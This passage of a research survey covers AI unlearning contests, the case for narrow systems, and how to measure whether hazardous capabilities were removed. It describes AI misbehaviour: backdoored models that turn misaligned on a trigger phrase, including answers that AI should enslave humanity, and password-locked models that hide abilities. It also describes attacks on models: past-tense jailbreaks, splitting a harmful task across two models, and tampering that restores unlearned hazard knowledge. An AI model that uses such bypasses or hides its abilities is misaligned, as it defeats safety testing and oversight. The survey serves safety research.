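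Ramakrishna and colleagues take the low score as a sign that some of the information was still in the model. But the formula treats an AUC of 0.02 the same as one of 0.98. At 0.98, the forgotten texts are still unusually easy for the model to predict, while at 0.02 they are so unusually hard to predict that this reveals they were deleted. The team itself, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), argues in *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* that such scores are not enough to judge whether unlearning has worked. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but the point is a good one, especially for hazards. Unusually poor predictions are a privacy problem because they reveal whose data the company deleted, but they would not be a concern if the deleted text were about growing a virus.

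The disqualified team, SHA256, shows the danger of a plain average. It had the highest final score, but its model got only 27.5 per cent on MMLU, where guessing would get about 25. It was disqualified because the organisers had also set a minimum of 37.1 per cent, three quarters of what the model scored before unlearning. Multiplying the three numbers instead of averaging them would also have put SHA256 (0.24) below AILS-NTUA (0.31).

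Even the winning method reduced the model's MMLU accuracy from 49.4 to 44.3 per cent and reportedly left it producing gibberish in response to certain prompts. Most teams stayed just above the minimum, and Ramakrishna and colleagues suspect that these teams deliberately stopped unlearning before they fell below it.

Ramakrishna and colleagues mention an awards leaderboard but no prize money. However, the winning team, AILS-NTUA, also won the Best System Paper award for all of SemEval-2025, which had eleven tasks, according to SemEval's *Best Task, Best Papers!!*. The judges look for strong analysis and a clear, reproducible method, and the paper need not describe the top-scoring system. So in at least one mainstream venue, work on making a model forget beat work on improving models' abilities. The organisers also suggest that a future contest could involve removing a whole class of abilities,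 such as writing code in a particular programming language, which would be much closer to removing a hazardous capability than making a model forget a biography is.

### Genμ and the unlearning workshops

The 2025 Generative Machine Unlearning Challenge, or Genμ, was about pictures. Entrants had to make Stable Diffusion v1.4, an open image generator, unable to draw certain things. The announcement, U&Me Workshop's *The Genμ Challenge @ U&Me 2025 Workshop*, promised a Forgetting-Retention Score that would balance erasing a concept against keeping related and unrelated ones. The organisers later replaced it with an Erasing-Retention-Robustness score, which Genμ Challenge's *About the Challenge* defines as the harmonic mean of five accuracies. They measure whether the model

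- fails to draw the erased concept,
- still draws unrelated things,
- still draws closely related things,
- fails when the prompt hints at the concept indirectly, and
- fails when someone has designed the prompt to get around the erasure.

If a model scored 0.95 on four of these and 0.20 on the last, a plain average would be 0.80, but the harmonic mean would be 0.54. An entrant therefore can't make up for a removal that clever prompts defeat with high scores on the other four.

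Testing closely related concepts is especially relevant to hazards. The organisers' example is that a model which can no longer draw golden retrievers should still be able to draw other breeds of dog. Similarly, a developer who removes a model's ability to write exploits needs to preserve its ability to debug code. The tie-breaker is less helpful because it favours the entry that changed the model's weights least, which may well be a shallow edit that is easy to reverse.

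In *Genm*, Thakral, Pathak and colleagues (2025) justify the challenge on grounds of privacy, copyright and ethical use, and report how existing methods perform on it. The three best teams could become co-authors of a paper on the results if they beat the baseline. Genμ Challenge answers a question about prizes but mentions no cash prize. The organisers collected the final models by email because of technical trouble on Kaggle, and their website still lists the winners as coming soon. There doesn't seem to be a public count of entrants.

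Masi (2026), in *Paper at COLM 2026 & organizing the 3rd U&Me workshop at ECCV'26!*, announces a third edition of the workshop that hosted the Genμ contest, at one of the main computer vision conferences, though it is unclear whether the contest returned. Another workshop, which held its second edition in Naples in September 2026, covers unlearning and privacy preservation (Savelli, 2026, *CFP*). ICML's *Machine Unlearning for Generative AI* describes a 2025 workshop with a wider scope, which covered harmful knowledge and invited experts in AI safety. These workshops give researchers somewhere to publish, but a workshop paper usually counts for less in a research career than a main conference paper.

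### Contests and funding aimed at hazards

*Amazon Nova AI Challenge*, by Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, describes a contest for which Amazon selected and funded ten university teams in 2025. Five teams built coding assistants from the same 8-billion-parameter model, and the other five built programs that tried to make the assistants misbehave. In a full tournament, each attacking program had 200 conversations with each assistant, for a total of 5,000.

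A defending team won a conversation if its assistant produced no insecure code, no malicious code and no detailed explanation of how to carry out a cyberattack. Software checked for insecure code, and three security experts judged the rest by majority vote. To stop teams from winning with an assistant that refused everything, Amazon also tested the assistants' usefulness and sharply reduced the scores of any that had become less useful than the original model. The winning defenders, from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, received $250,000.

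This competition offered real money for containing a hazard, but it mostly rewarded limits on access. If an attacker's request was clearly malicious and the assistant replied with any code at all, the attacker won, even if the code was harmless. The judges therefore measured whether the assistant complied with malicious requests, not whether it could hack. Defending teams could also put filters around the model. Attackers never saw the weights, so removing the ability gained a team nothing over training its model to refuse reliably.

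Other hazard prizes reward measurement. The Center for AI Safety's SafeBench competition offered 250,000 dollars for new safety benchmarks and announced its winners in 2025. One winner was Cybench, a hacking test that also counts towards Epoch AI's general capability index, so developers get a little credit there for models that hack well. Tests like this are needed to check whether a hazardous ability has been removed, but SafeBench did not pay anyone to build a model that does badly on them.

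Some funding goes to removing hazardous capabilities. In 2025 the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) asked for proposals in technical AI safety, expected to spend about $40 million, and listed robust unlearning as one of 21 research areas. The UK's AI Security Institute offered grants for work on safeguards through a £5 million fund, and its staff worked with the research group EleutherAI on the filtering experiments of O'Brien and colleagues. Both budgets covered many other subjects, so it is unclear how much went to removal.

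The international iGEM competition in synthetic biology is a possible model. Student teams engineer organisms to do new things, and the organisers have also given a special award for work on safety and security. The award concerns organisms and laboratory practice rather than language models, but it shows that a contest about new abilities can also give credit for limiting them.

### How big are these contests?

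Only a few contests have published comparable figures. Among mainstream contests, AIcrowd's *Meta CRAG Challenge 2025 Winners Announcement* (2025) reports on a contest in answering questions using outside sources, and the ARC Prize organisers have published figures for their 2025 contest.

| Contest | Participants | Entries | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS unlearning, 2023 | 1,338 people in 1,121 teams | 1,923 | Forgetting private data |
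| SemEval Task 4, 2025 | Nearly 70 people | Over 100 | Forgetting stories and personal data |
| Amazon Nova, 2025 | 10 selected teams | By selection only | Not helping hackers or writing insecure code |
| Meta CRAG, 2025 | Over 900 people | Over 5,000 | Answering questions |
| ARC Prize, 2025 | 1,455 teams | 15,154 | Solving unfamiliar puzzles |

The NeurIPS unlearning contest attracted more people than Meta's and nearly as many teams as ARC's, even though it offered no Kaggle medals. This is some evidence that researchers will work on limiting models if someone sets a clear task and offers a prize. But its teams averaged fewer than two entries each, compared with about ten for ARC. The ARC Prize fund for 2026 was $2 million, 40 times the unlearning contest's.

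Several neighbouring contests at NeurIPS in 2023 rewarded transfer, which gives some idea of the field's usual incentives. In one, entrants predicted how cells would respond to drugs in conditions they had no data for. Others tested rain forecasts in a later year and in different regions, or software agents with unfamiliar partners. The closest thing to a hazard contest was the Trojan Detection Challenge, which had a track that awarded points for provoking a language model into undesirable behaviour that its developers had trained it to avoid.

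### Do the scores reward narrowness?

The unlearning and safety contests all checked what a model could still do, so an entrant couldn't win just by building a weak one. They rewarded limiting some capabilities while preserving others, which is also what safety policy needs.

None of these contests retrained the finished models to see how quickly the deleted knowledge came back. Genμ tested models with clever prompts, Amazon tested them with persistent conversations, and the NeurIPS and SemEval organisers looked for statistical traces of the deleted data. Retraining matters less for privacy, because someone who already has a person's data doesn't need to extract it from a model. For weapons knowledge in open-weight models, retraining is probably the main threat. A method could win any of these contests and still be undone by a few minutes of retraining once a developer had published the weights.

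### Papers on non-transfer

Leading conferences have published research on non-transferable learning, which trains a model to fail on chosen data. Hong and colleagues list eleven methods published by the end of 2024. ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and CVPR, the leading computer vision conference, each published three. Two other computer vision conferences, a natural language processing conference, a security conference and a journal each published one. Seven of the eleven came out in 2024, so interest was growing.

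The usual justification is intellectual property. An owner can train a model to fail on images that carry a hidden mark. If a suspected copy fails on the same marked images, the owner has evidence of theft. The owner can also train a model to work only on marked images and give the mark to paying customers. Hong and colleagues also describe a safety use. Customers who are allowed to retrain a company's language model on their own data may undo its safety training, deliberately or by accident, and these methods can make that harder.

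Like the contests, these papers aim to limit models selectively. Hong and colleagues score a method by averaging its accuracy where it should work with its error rate where it should fail. On one pair of ten-category image collections, the best method scores 89 out of 100 and an ordinary, unrestricted model scores 61. A model that guesses at random would score 50, so making a model bad at everything scores worse than leaving it unrestricted.

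The list includes no rejected papers, so we can't tell whether reviewers are harder on non-transfer than on other work. But eleven papers in such venues rule out the extreme version of the incentive argument, in which limiting transfer earns no credit. Reviewers also seem not to have been strict about durability, since four of the eleven papers tested neither of the two main kinds of retraining attack, and none tested both. One attack in Hong and colleagues' benchmark needs only a small set of images from the permitted collection, yet it raised accuracy on the blocked collection from 10–25 per cent to 44–64 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for an unrestricted model. That attack was introduced in one of the eleven papers, which CVPR published partly for showing that earlier methods did not last.

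## Would aiming research at narrower systems reduce the danger?

Unlearning contests start with a general model and remove something from it. Some researchers argue that the field should instead stop making general models its main goal and give credit for programs that each do one job well, because these would be easier to secure, test and control. This would probably reduce the danger of losing control of an AI system. It would do much less to prevent deliberate misuse, which is the aim of most restrictions on hacking and weapons knowledge.

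### The case for specialised systems

*A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) defines a system as general if outside users can ask it to do many different tasks, regardless of how it works inside. By this definition, a model with trillions of parameters is specialised if it only offers users recommendations of what to watch. A company could therefore turn a general model into a specialised system just by limiting access to it, for example through an interface that only translates.

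They give four arguments, and the first is about security. Developers make models general by training large networks on huge amounts of mixed web text, and both the size and the mixture help attackers. In a poisoning attack, someone plants harmful examples in the training data. The main defence is to throw out examples that look unlike the rest, but in a large model the honest examples also look unlike one another. Suppose that d independent numbers, each with a variance of 1, describe how an example would change the model. The typical distance between two honest examples is then about √(2d), which is 2 when d is 2 and about 141 when d is 10,000. A poisoned example can therefore be far from the average without standing out. Mixed data makes this worse, because a forged political rant is easy to spot among heart scans but not in a crawl of the web.

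This argument is sound, but it is more about size and data than breadth. A recommendation system with trillions of parameters would have the same weaknesses, even though El-Mhamdi and colleagues would call it specialised.

Their argument from engineering is better. Engineers usually build complicated systems from modules that each do one job, so that they can test or replace one module without touching the others. SHA-256, which computes a short fingerprint of any file, does so little that cryptographers have studied it thoroughly for decades. When a module's job is clearly defined, engineers can also see what access it needs. A translation module doesn't need a webcam or an internet connection, so an attacker who takes it over shouldn't find either. This protection fails if other parts of the system use the module's output without checking it. For example, a language model that answers email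 can spread a malicious message even though it only writes text.

The economic argument for specialisation goes back to Adam Smith's pin factory, where splitting the work into eighteen operations made the workers far more productive, and to David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage. Suppose a general model can check 10 contracts or read 10 X-rays in a minute, and a specialised one can check 1 contract or read 8 X-rays. The general model is better at both jobs, but it gives up one contract for every X-ray it reads, while the specialised model gives up only an eighth of one. Together they get more done if the specialised model reads the X-rays, but this assumes the general model's time is scarce. A company can run another copy, so the better choice depends on what each model costs to run.

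The last argument draws on the sociologist Émile Durkheim, who thought that the division of labour holds industrial societies together because specialists depend on one another and form professional bodies that settle disputes. El-Mhamdi and colleagues see a parallel in the organisations that set standards for the web. They contrast this with the company town, where one firm was the employer, landlord, shopkeeper and school board, and which mostly died out. The analogy is suggestive, but company towns declined partly because governments took over their functions, so their decline is weak evidence about software.

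El-Mhamdi and colleagues also take on the best statistical argument for generality, Stein's paradox. Suppose someone measures k unrelated quantities, where k is at least 3, and each measurement xᵢ has random error with a variance of 1. The obvious estimate of each quantity is its own measurement. But the estimates

(1 − (k − 2) / Σxⱼ²) · xᵢ

which use all the measurements to shrink each one, have a lower expected total squared error whatever the true values are. With ten quantities that all happen to be zero, the expected total falls from 10 to 2. The gain shrinks as the true values move away from zero, but it never quite disappears. Learning from everything at once can therefore beat learning each subject separately, which may be part of the reason that general models do so well.

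They reply that pooling can take much more computing, and that the theorem assumes all the data are safe to learn from. They could also have replied that the theorem concerns the total error, which doesn't matter to a hospital that only wants its X-rays read. Pooling can increase the error for one particular quantity even when it lowers the total.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) describes artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people, as the combination of three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. Risk tends to rise with each, and a system that has all three is the hardest to control. International agendas for safety research have since adopted this way of thinking about which systems are dangerous.

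AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is extremely good at one task but has no autonomy or breadth. A robotic lawnmower has autonomy but little intelligence or breadth. A future self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would have both autonomy and intelligence, but it could only drive, so nobody would expect it to escape human control.

| Property | Ways to limit it | Main difficulty |
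|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Build systems that don't pursue goals, or confine agents to a closed environment | Customers want agents that can act |
| Generality | Filter the training data, unlearn a subject, or distil one subject into a smaller model | Retraining can restore what was lost |
| Intelligence | Send easy requests to a weaker model | Hard tasks still need a strong one |

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) are willing to keep AI systems general as long as the systems have no agency. They think a system can escape human control only if it has intelligence, goals of its own, and "affordances", meaning ways to act on the world, so taking away any one of these should remove most of the risk. They propose to build a "Scientist AI" that would know a great deal about the world but have no goals, and would only estimate how likely an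 answer is to be true.

A developer could train a narrow agent on limited data for a single task, or distil it from a general model, and then let it act only within its field, such as driving a car or running laboratory equipment. Bengio and colleagues think people might be able to operate such agents safely if the agents' abilities were limited enough. But they don't think narrowness removes the risk entirely, and they warn that several narrow systems could collude.

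The arguments above concern systems that act against their operators' wishes, but a person could also use a perfectly obedient system to make a weapon. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use even a Scientist AI, which has no goals and takes no actions, to design a biological weapon. They propose having another copy of the system check each question and answer, and withholding answers that are too likely to cause harm. In the wider debate, this would count as limiting access to a very knowledgeable model.

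### General services without a general agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that the field could have the benefits of general intelligence without building a general agent. He called his alternative comprehensive AI services. He describes AI systems as products of research and development that perform tasks, or provide services, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Research and development is itself a collection of tasks, so AI can gradually automate it. Once it has done so, people can ask for a new service and get one. In a talk that year, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler said, "Automated service development is general intelligence". Breadth then belongs to the whole collection of services and the process that produces them, so no single program needs broad goals.

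Drexler argues that one can limit a service's purpose without limiting its knowledge. A translation program, for example, works better with broad knowledge of the world. This fits today's language models fairly well, since companies build many focused products on top of one broad model. Unlike removal, though, his proposal leaves hazardous knowledge in a service that has everything useful for translating a virology paper, so safety depends on keeping the service to its task.

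The talk presents the idea mostly as a forecast and partly as a recommendation. One weakness of the forecast is that some people will want to hand over open-ended jobs, such as earning money with little supervision, and a collection of services that waits for instructions can't do those jobs. Customers have already taken to AI agents quickly.

### Is AGI the wrong goal?

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, make a case that has less to do with danger than with bad research. Two of the sixteen authors, El-Mhamdi and Tighanimine, also wrote the case for specialisation. They describe six traps that talk of AGI makes worse:

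- People use the same word for different goals and think that they agree.
- Vague goals lead to experiments that can't fail.
- Researchers present choices about values as purely technical.
- Luck or incentives, more than merit, decide which goals the field adopts.
- Developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for.
- Communities and disciplines with relevant knowledge have no say.

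"Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research" describes a trap called the "goal lottery", in which luck and incentives shape the goals researchers pursue. It argues that researchers chase top benchmark scores because these bring money and reputation, although the scores are a poor guide to how well a model works in real use. It also doubts that ARC, a benchmark meant to counter this habit, does more good than harm, since ARC has become another score to chase. A second trap, "generality debt", is relying on a system's flexibility to put off decisions, much as programmers take shortcuts that they later have to repair. The paper counts at least eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning and finds that most papers that rely on the word don't define it.

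They propose pursuing many specific goals, chosen with more people involved. They admit they can't rule out that a better definition of AGI would solve these problems, but they think that a single grand goal works against having many goals, and that the term now carries too much hype to be rescued. ICML published the paper, so the field does give some credit for criticizing its most ambitious goal. But a goal can be specific and still dangerous, such as finding flaws in web browsers and proving that they are exploitable.

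Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, links generality to danger through the "curse of flexibility", an idea from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. The strength of steel limits what a bridge designer can attempt, but software has no such physical limit, so its designers can keep adding functions until nobody understands what the program should do or should never do. Dobbe considers general-purpose AI the extreme case and concludes that many safety-critical jobs call for simpler models.

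Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues (2026) built a model of roughly this kind in *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence*. It has only 37.5 million parameters, analyses how beams bend under load, and is designed to be useless for anything else. Nobody could write an exploit with it. But Dobbe also insists that safety is a property of a whole system, including the people who use it, and never of a model alone. Facial recognition is a very narrow task, yet one of Dobbe's examples is a facial recognition program that works perfectly and lets an oppressive government pick out the people it wants to persecute.

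### A narrow program that designed poisons

In the best-known demonstration of a hazardous narrow system, a team at a drug-discovery company adapted its software to look for nerve agents. A team member described the experiment at an arms-control conference in 2021, and Fabio Urbina and colleagues published it in 2022. The software proposes new molecules and scores them, and it normally gives a lower score to molecules it predicts will be toxic. The team reversed that part of the scoring so that predicted toxicity raised the score.

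In under six hours, the program generated tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons and new structures that it predicted to be even more toxic. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* mentions that the team used publicly available data and that the results included the nerve agent VX.

Nobody made any of the molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of AI in drug design, points out that the experiment therefore shows how easily someone can redirect such a program, but doesn't show that the new structures would be poisonous. To use one, someone would still have to synthesise it without being killed in the process, and then deliver it.

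In Aguirre's scheme, this program belongs with AlphaFold. It can't hold a conversation or act on its own. It was dangerous because it did exactly what the team asked and worked well in one field. The developer couldn't easily have removed the hazardous part, because a drug designer needs to predict toxicity to protect patients.

The case still gives some support to the argument for narrower systems. The program could help with only one stage of making a weapon, so an attacker would need expertise from elsewhere for the rest. A general assistant could in principle help a beginner with every stage, explain mistakes and suggest what to try next. Aiming research at narrow systems may well lower the danger from amateurs, but it is less likely to stop a trained chemist, who needs help only with the hard part.

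### Narrow parts and general wholes

That protection weakens if people can combine narrow systems. El-Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that any general ability is, in principle, a composition of many specialised operations, which is how an ordinary computer works. Drexler's scheme relies on the same fact, and he lists among its risks that it could empower bad actors. A collection of systems that can supply any service on request can supply a hazardous one, unless somebody controls the requests.

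Models that each pass a safety test on their own might still be dangerous together. In 2024 Erik Jones and colleagues showed that a person can split a harmful task between two language models. A strong model with good safeguards solves the difficult but innocent-looking pieces, and a weak model without safeguards does the rest. Splitting the task takes some skill, but a capable AI agent could do that too.

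General models may also outsell narrow ones, whatever researchers prefer. Customers want broad products, and general models are often better even at specialized tasks. In 2023 Bloomberg trained a 50-billion-parameter model on a mixture of financial and general text. Other researchers soon found that GPT-4, which wasn't built for finance, beat it on several financial tests. Stein's paradox gives one reason to expect such results. But specialized models have kept an advantage in some fields. Leitão Filho and colleagues cite AlphaFold and the weather model GraphCast, both of which learn mostly from measurements and very little from text. A policy of crediting narrow systems would probably meet the least resistance in fields like these. Computer hacking isn't such a field, because general language models are best at programming.

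### Safety needs transfer too

The discussion so far has been about the dangers of transfer, but a developer also needs a model's good behaviour to transfer, because nobody can list in advance every situation the model will meet.

Developers train models on examples of dangerous requests to refuse, and the refusals have to transfer to phrasings that the examples didn't include. In 2024 Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion tested this by putting harmful requests in the past tense, asking how people used to do something. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, complied with 1 per cent of the direct requests. When the researchers tried up to 20 past-tense versions of each request, it complied with at least one version of 88 per cent of them. Its refusals had mostly failed to transfer across a trivial change of grammar. The researchers found that adding past-tense examples to a model's training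 could fix the problem, but this fix covered only the one gap they already knew about.

Good behaviour sometimes carries over to situations that training barely covered. In 2022, OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models to follow instructions using almost entirely English examples, and the models also became better at following instructions in other languages. But a model acting as an agent often complies with harmful requests that it would refuse as a chatbot.

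A system's intended goal can also fail to transfer to new situations, even when its skills do. Bengio and colleagues describe "goal misgeneralisation", in which a system learns a different goal from the intended one but behaves as intended throughout training and testing because both goals produce the same behaviour there. In 2022, for example, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still jumped skilfully over the obstacles but often ran past the coin to the end.

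This combination is worrying in a capable model, and making the model narrower doesn't rule it out, since the agent showed it despite being able to play only one game. A narrower system does have the advantage of encountering fewer unfamiliar situations, but it still encounters some. A self-driving car, for example, has to stop for a pedestrian in a costume it has never seen.

### When narrow training changes behaviour broadly

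Behaviour can also transfer when nobody wants it to. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, giving the finished model extra training on 6,000 examples of computer code. In each example, a user asked for help with a program, and the reply contained a security flaw without mentioning it. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, they classed about 20 per cent of its answers as misaligned, such as saying that AI should enslave humanity or giving dangerous advice. The original model gave no misaligned answers to the same questions.

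They called the effect emergent misalignment and tried several variations to find the cause. A model trained on the same number of secure programs showed no such change. A model trained on examples in which the user asked for flawed code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, rarely showed it. The most likely explanation is that the original examples taught the model to act like someone who secretly harms the people who ask for help. In another version, the model wrote flawed code only when the request contained a certain phrase, and its other answers were misaligned only when the phrase was there. A tester who didn't know the phrase would probably have missed the problem.

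Other teams have produced the effect with different material. Edward Turner and colleagues (2025) used bad medical advice, risky financial tips and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Up to 40 per cent of the resulting answers were misaligned, nearly all of them coherent. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the misalignment is broad but uneven, so a model may answer some questions much worse than others. They could partly predict which answers would get worse by looking at how the model processed the questions before the extra training. They also varied the training schedule, hoping that the model would learn the narrow task without changing its other behaviour, but found no strong run that did better on broad alignment while learning the task equally well. In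 separate work, Turner and colleagues kept the misalignment narrow, but they had to penalise the model for changing its answers on other subjects.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *An Emergent Mirage*. They trained models alternately on bad and good examples several times. They reproduced emergent misalignment, but found that both the damage and the repair depended heavily on superficial features of the training examples. Earlier studies had reported that a little good training quickly restores a model, but most of that rapid recovery disappeared once Rao and colleagues controlled for response length. A developer who relied on a quick repair might therefore have changed little besides the length of the model's answers.

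*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) addresses another weakness, which is that the effect is often reduced to one percentage. It tests eight open-weight models on thirteen sets of training examples, with harmless sets for comparison, and scores eight kinds of bad behaviour separately. Two models with the same overall rate can be misaligned in different ways, as when one might give reckless advice and the other might deceive people.

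The effect seems real, although its size depends a good deal on the data and on how researchers measure it. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to make AI safer through specialised systems, because the cheapest way to make one is to tune a general model. The tuned model may have a narrow purpose and still behave differently in everything else it can do. A model trained from scratch on beams avoids this, but only because it has no other abilities for the training to affect.

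### Can good conduct earn credit by itself?

Skill and conduct don't always transfer together. The agent that ran past the coin, for example, kept its skill but lost its goal. In experiments by Shibaev and colleagues, tuning a model for one coding benchmark often failed to improve its performance on closely related coding tasks. In Betley's experiment, tuning on bad code changed answers about politics and daily life. The models and methods differed, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it gives some reason to think researchers could encourage one kind of transfer without the other.

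The correlations Ren and colleagues reported support the same conclusion. More capable models recognised moral considerations better, but they were easier to jailbreak and flattered users more. Getting models to behave well therefore seems to take work beyond making them more capable, which is a reason to credit that work separately.

It should also be possible to give such credit without rewarding a hazardous skill. A model that declines a dangerous request in English, in Zulu, in the past tense and halfway through a long task has shown that its refusal transfers. A model that couldn't have carried out the request would do just as well.

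Recognising a dangerous request is harder to separate from knowing how to carry it out when the danger is well hidden. Anyone can recognise a plain request for a nerve agent, but it takes a chemist to notice that an odd question about solvents is a step towards making one. Bengio and colleagues require a guardrail to be at least as capable as the system it guards. To recognise every disguised request, a model may therefore need much of the knowledge its developer would like to remove. One answer is to put that knowledge in a separate classifier that the company keeps private.

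That doesn't work for open-weight models, whose good conduct has to be in the model itself. Such conduct gives some protection against careless users, but little against someone who sets out to retrain the model, since 6,000 examples were enough to change GPT-4o's behaviour on subjects the examples didn't cover. A developer who publishes the weights therefore can't rely on good conduct instead of removing hazardous capabilities, however well the conduct transfers.

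## How could bounded generality be measured and credited?

A developer that publishes a model's weights has to rely on removing the dangerous ability, so it needs to show that the ability is gone and that the rest of the model still works. "Bounded generality" means broad ability combined with a tested, lasting inability in specified hazardous domains. The field has no standard score for it. The measure below is an illustration with invented numbers, but it is close to a formula researchers already use.

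### Two numbers for one removal

Testers begin with the original model. Let U₀ be its score on legitimate tasks and H₀ its score on a test of the hazardous ability. After the removal, they run the legitimate tasks again and get U₁. They also repeat the hazard test, but that result depends on how hard someone has tried to bring the ability back. So let H₁(B) be the hazard score once a tester has spent a budget B on restoring the ability, and let c be the score that a model would get by guessing. Then

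retained utility = U₁ / U₀

containment = (H₀ − H₁(B)) / (H₀ − c)

Containment is 1 when the hazard score falls to chance, and 0 when the removal makes no difference. The formula includes c because a model without the hazardous knowledge still gets some multiple-choice questions right by guessing. WMDP's questions have four options, so guessing scores 25 per cent, as *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) points out.

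Suppose a removal lowers a model's legitimate score from 70 to 68 and its hazard score from 80 to 30. Retained utility is 68/70, or 0.97, and containment is 50/55, or 0.91. A tester then uses the budget to retrain the model, which raises the hazard score to 62 and lowers containment to 18/55, or 0.33. The 0.91 figure may be the relevant one for a model that people can reach only over a network, but the 0.33 figure is the relevant one for an open-weight model, because anyone with the same budget can retrain it in the same way.

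| Model | U | H | Retained utility | Containment | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 80 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
| After removal, nothing spent | 68 | 30 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| After removal, budget spent | 68 | 62 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| A model that guesses every answer | 25 | 25 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.68 |

The last column shows the problem with averaging the two numbers. If the legitimate test also has four options, a useless model that guesses every answer gets a higher average than the restored model. Multiplying the numbers gives the same order (0.36 against 0.32). Subtracting chance from the utility scores as well would fix this case, but any single score still depends on how much usefulness is taken to offset a given amount of danger, and there is no obvious way to decide that. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) argues similarly that when a deployed system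 could cause a harm too severe to price, the operator should set a limit on the harm's probability, reject any system that exceeds it, and only then compare the rest on value and cost.

Experiments show how much information a combined score can leave out. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied eight unlearning methods to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, then tried eleven ways of recovering its knowledge of hazardous biology. Their score is the fall in hazard minus the loss of utility, all divided by H₀ − c, so that 1 is ideal. The table shows that score beside the two separate numbers, calculated from their results for four of the methods. The final column covers tampering, which means changing the model's weights or internal activations.

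| Method | Combined score | Retained utility | Containment on delivery | Containment after the most effective tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaking | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.09 |
| ELM | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.02 | −0.02 |
| RMU | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| TAR | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.93 | 0.76 |

ELM has a nearly perfect combined score, but after tampering the model did slightly better on the hazardous questions than the original had. TAR, which was designed to resist tampering, kept about four fifths of its containment but ruined the model's ability to write fluently. Its combined score of 0.09 is a fair warning to customers, but a researcher using that score to find a method that lasts would have passed over the only one that did. Che and colleagues report the results after tampering but don't include them in the score.

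The budget also needs a definition. It could be measured in training tokens, computing or money, and the definition should include the data and expertise the tester had. Money is the easiest to relate to real attackers, but a fixed sum buys more computing each year. Testers should ideally publish H₁ for several budgets, because restrictions that take 100,000 dollars to overcome are quite different from ones that take 100.

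Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) add a useful restriction in *TamperBench*. They try 40 settings of each attack on each model and keep the most harmful result that lowers the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than 10 per cent. Without this restriction, the attacked model may comply with every harmful request but be too damaged to help anyone. All 21 open-weight models tested became highly compliant within the limit. The experiment measured willingness to answer more than knowledge, but the same restriction would make sense for H₁(B).

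### What a good score can hide

Both numbers compare a model with its own earlier version, so a developer can look good by starting with a weak model. Testers should publish the raw scores as well. If the original model scores 30 on the hazard test, where chance is 25, it has almost no hazardous capability to remove, and a two-point change moves containment by 0.4.

Retained utility can also hide a large loss in one subject. If a model's average score across twenty subjects falls from 70 to 68, it may have lost two points in every subject or 40 points in one. Retained utility is 0.97 in both cases, so the subjects closest to the hazard need their own scores.

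For some hazards, it may be impossible to score high on both numbers. Suppose half of the hacking tasks a model can do need only ordinary programming. Chance performance on hacking tasks is close to zero, because random guessing almost never produces a working exploit. Containment then can't exceed 0.5 unless the developer also damages the model's programming ability. A developer who reports containment of 0.9 with no loss of programming ability has either found a way to separate the skills or used a test that leaves out the tasks that need only programming.

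The scores also have ordinary statistical error. On a test of 300 questions, a score of 30 per cent has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way. Containment in the worked example could therefore be anywhere from about 0.81 to 1.00, even if the original model's score were exact.

### Can anyone prove an inability?

A successful exploit proves that a model can write one, but a failed attempt is only weak evidence that it can't. If a tester makes 100 independent attempts and all fail, the true success rate could still be about 3 per cent. At that rate, an attacker who made another 100 attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. This assumes that the attacker is no more skilful than the tester. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* accepts that current tests can't rule out a given harmful capability, and that the worst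 behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst possible.

H₁(B) is therefore the highest score anyone has reached so far within the budget. As more people try to beat that score, a containment figure can only stay the same or fall, like the record time for cracking a safe.

A model may also have an ability that ordinary tests miss. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained "password-locked" models, which did well on a task only when the prompt contained a certain password. A small amount of retraining on good answers often restored the full ability without the password. Retraining can therefore test for hidden abilities as well as for durability, though a tester can't always tell whether the model still had the skill or quickly relearned it. The difference matters little for an open-weight model, because an attacker who retrains it gets the skill either way.

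Retraining tests are worth running on closed models too. Che and colleagues found that retraining usually recovered more hazardous knowledge than the best prompts did, so it gives a cautious estimate of what some future prompt might recover. They compare this to engineers testing buildings for loads well beyond those they expect.

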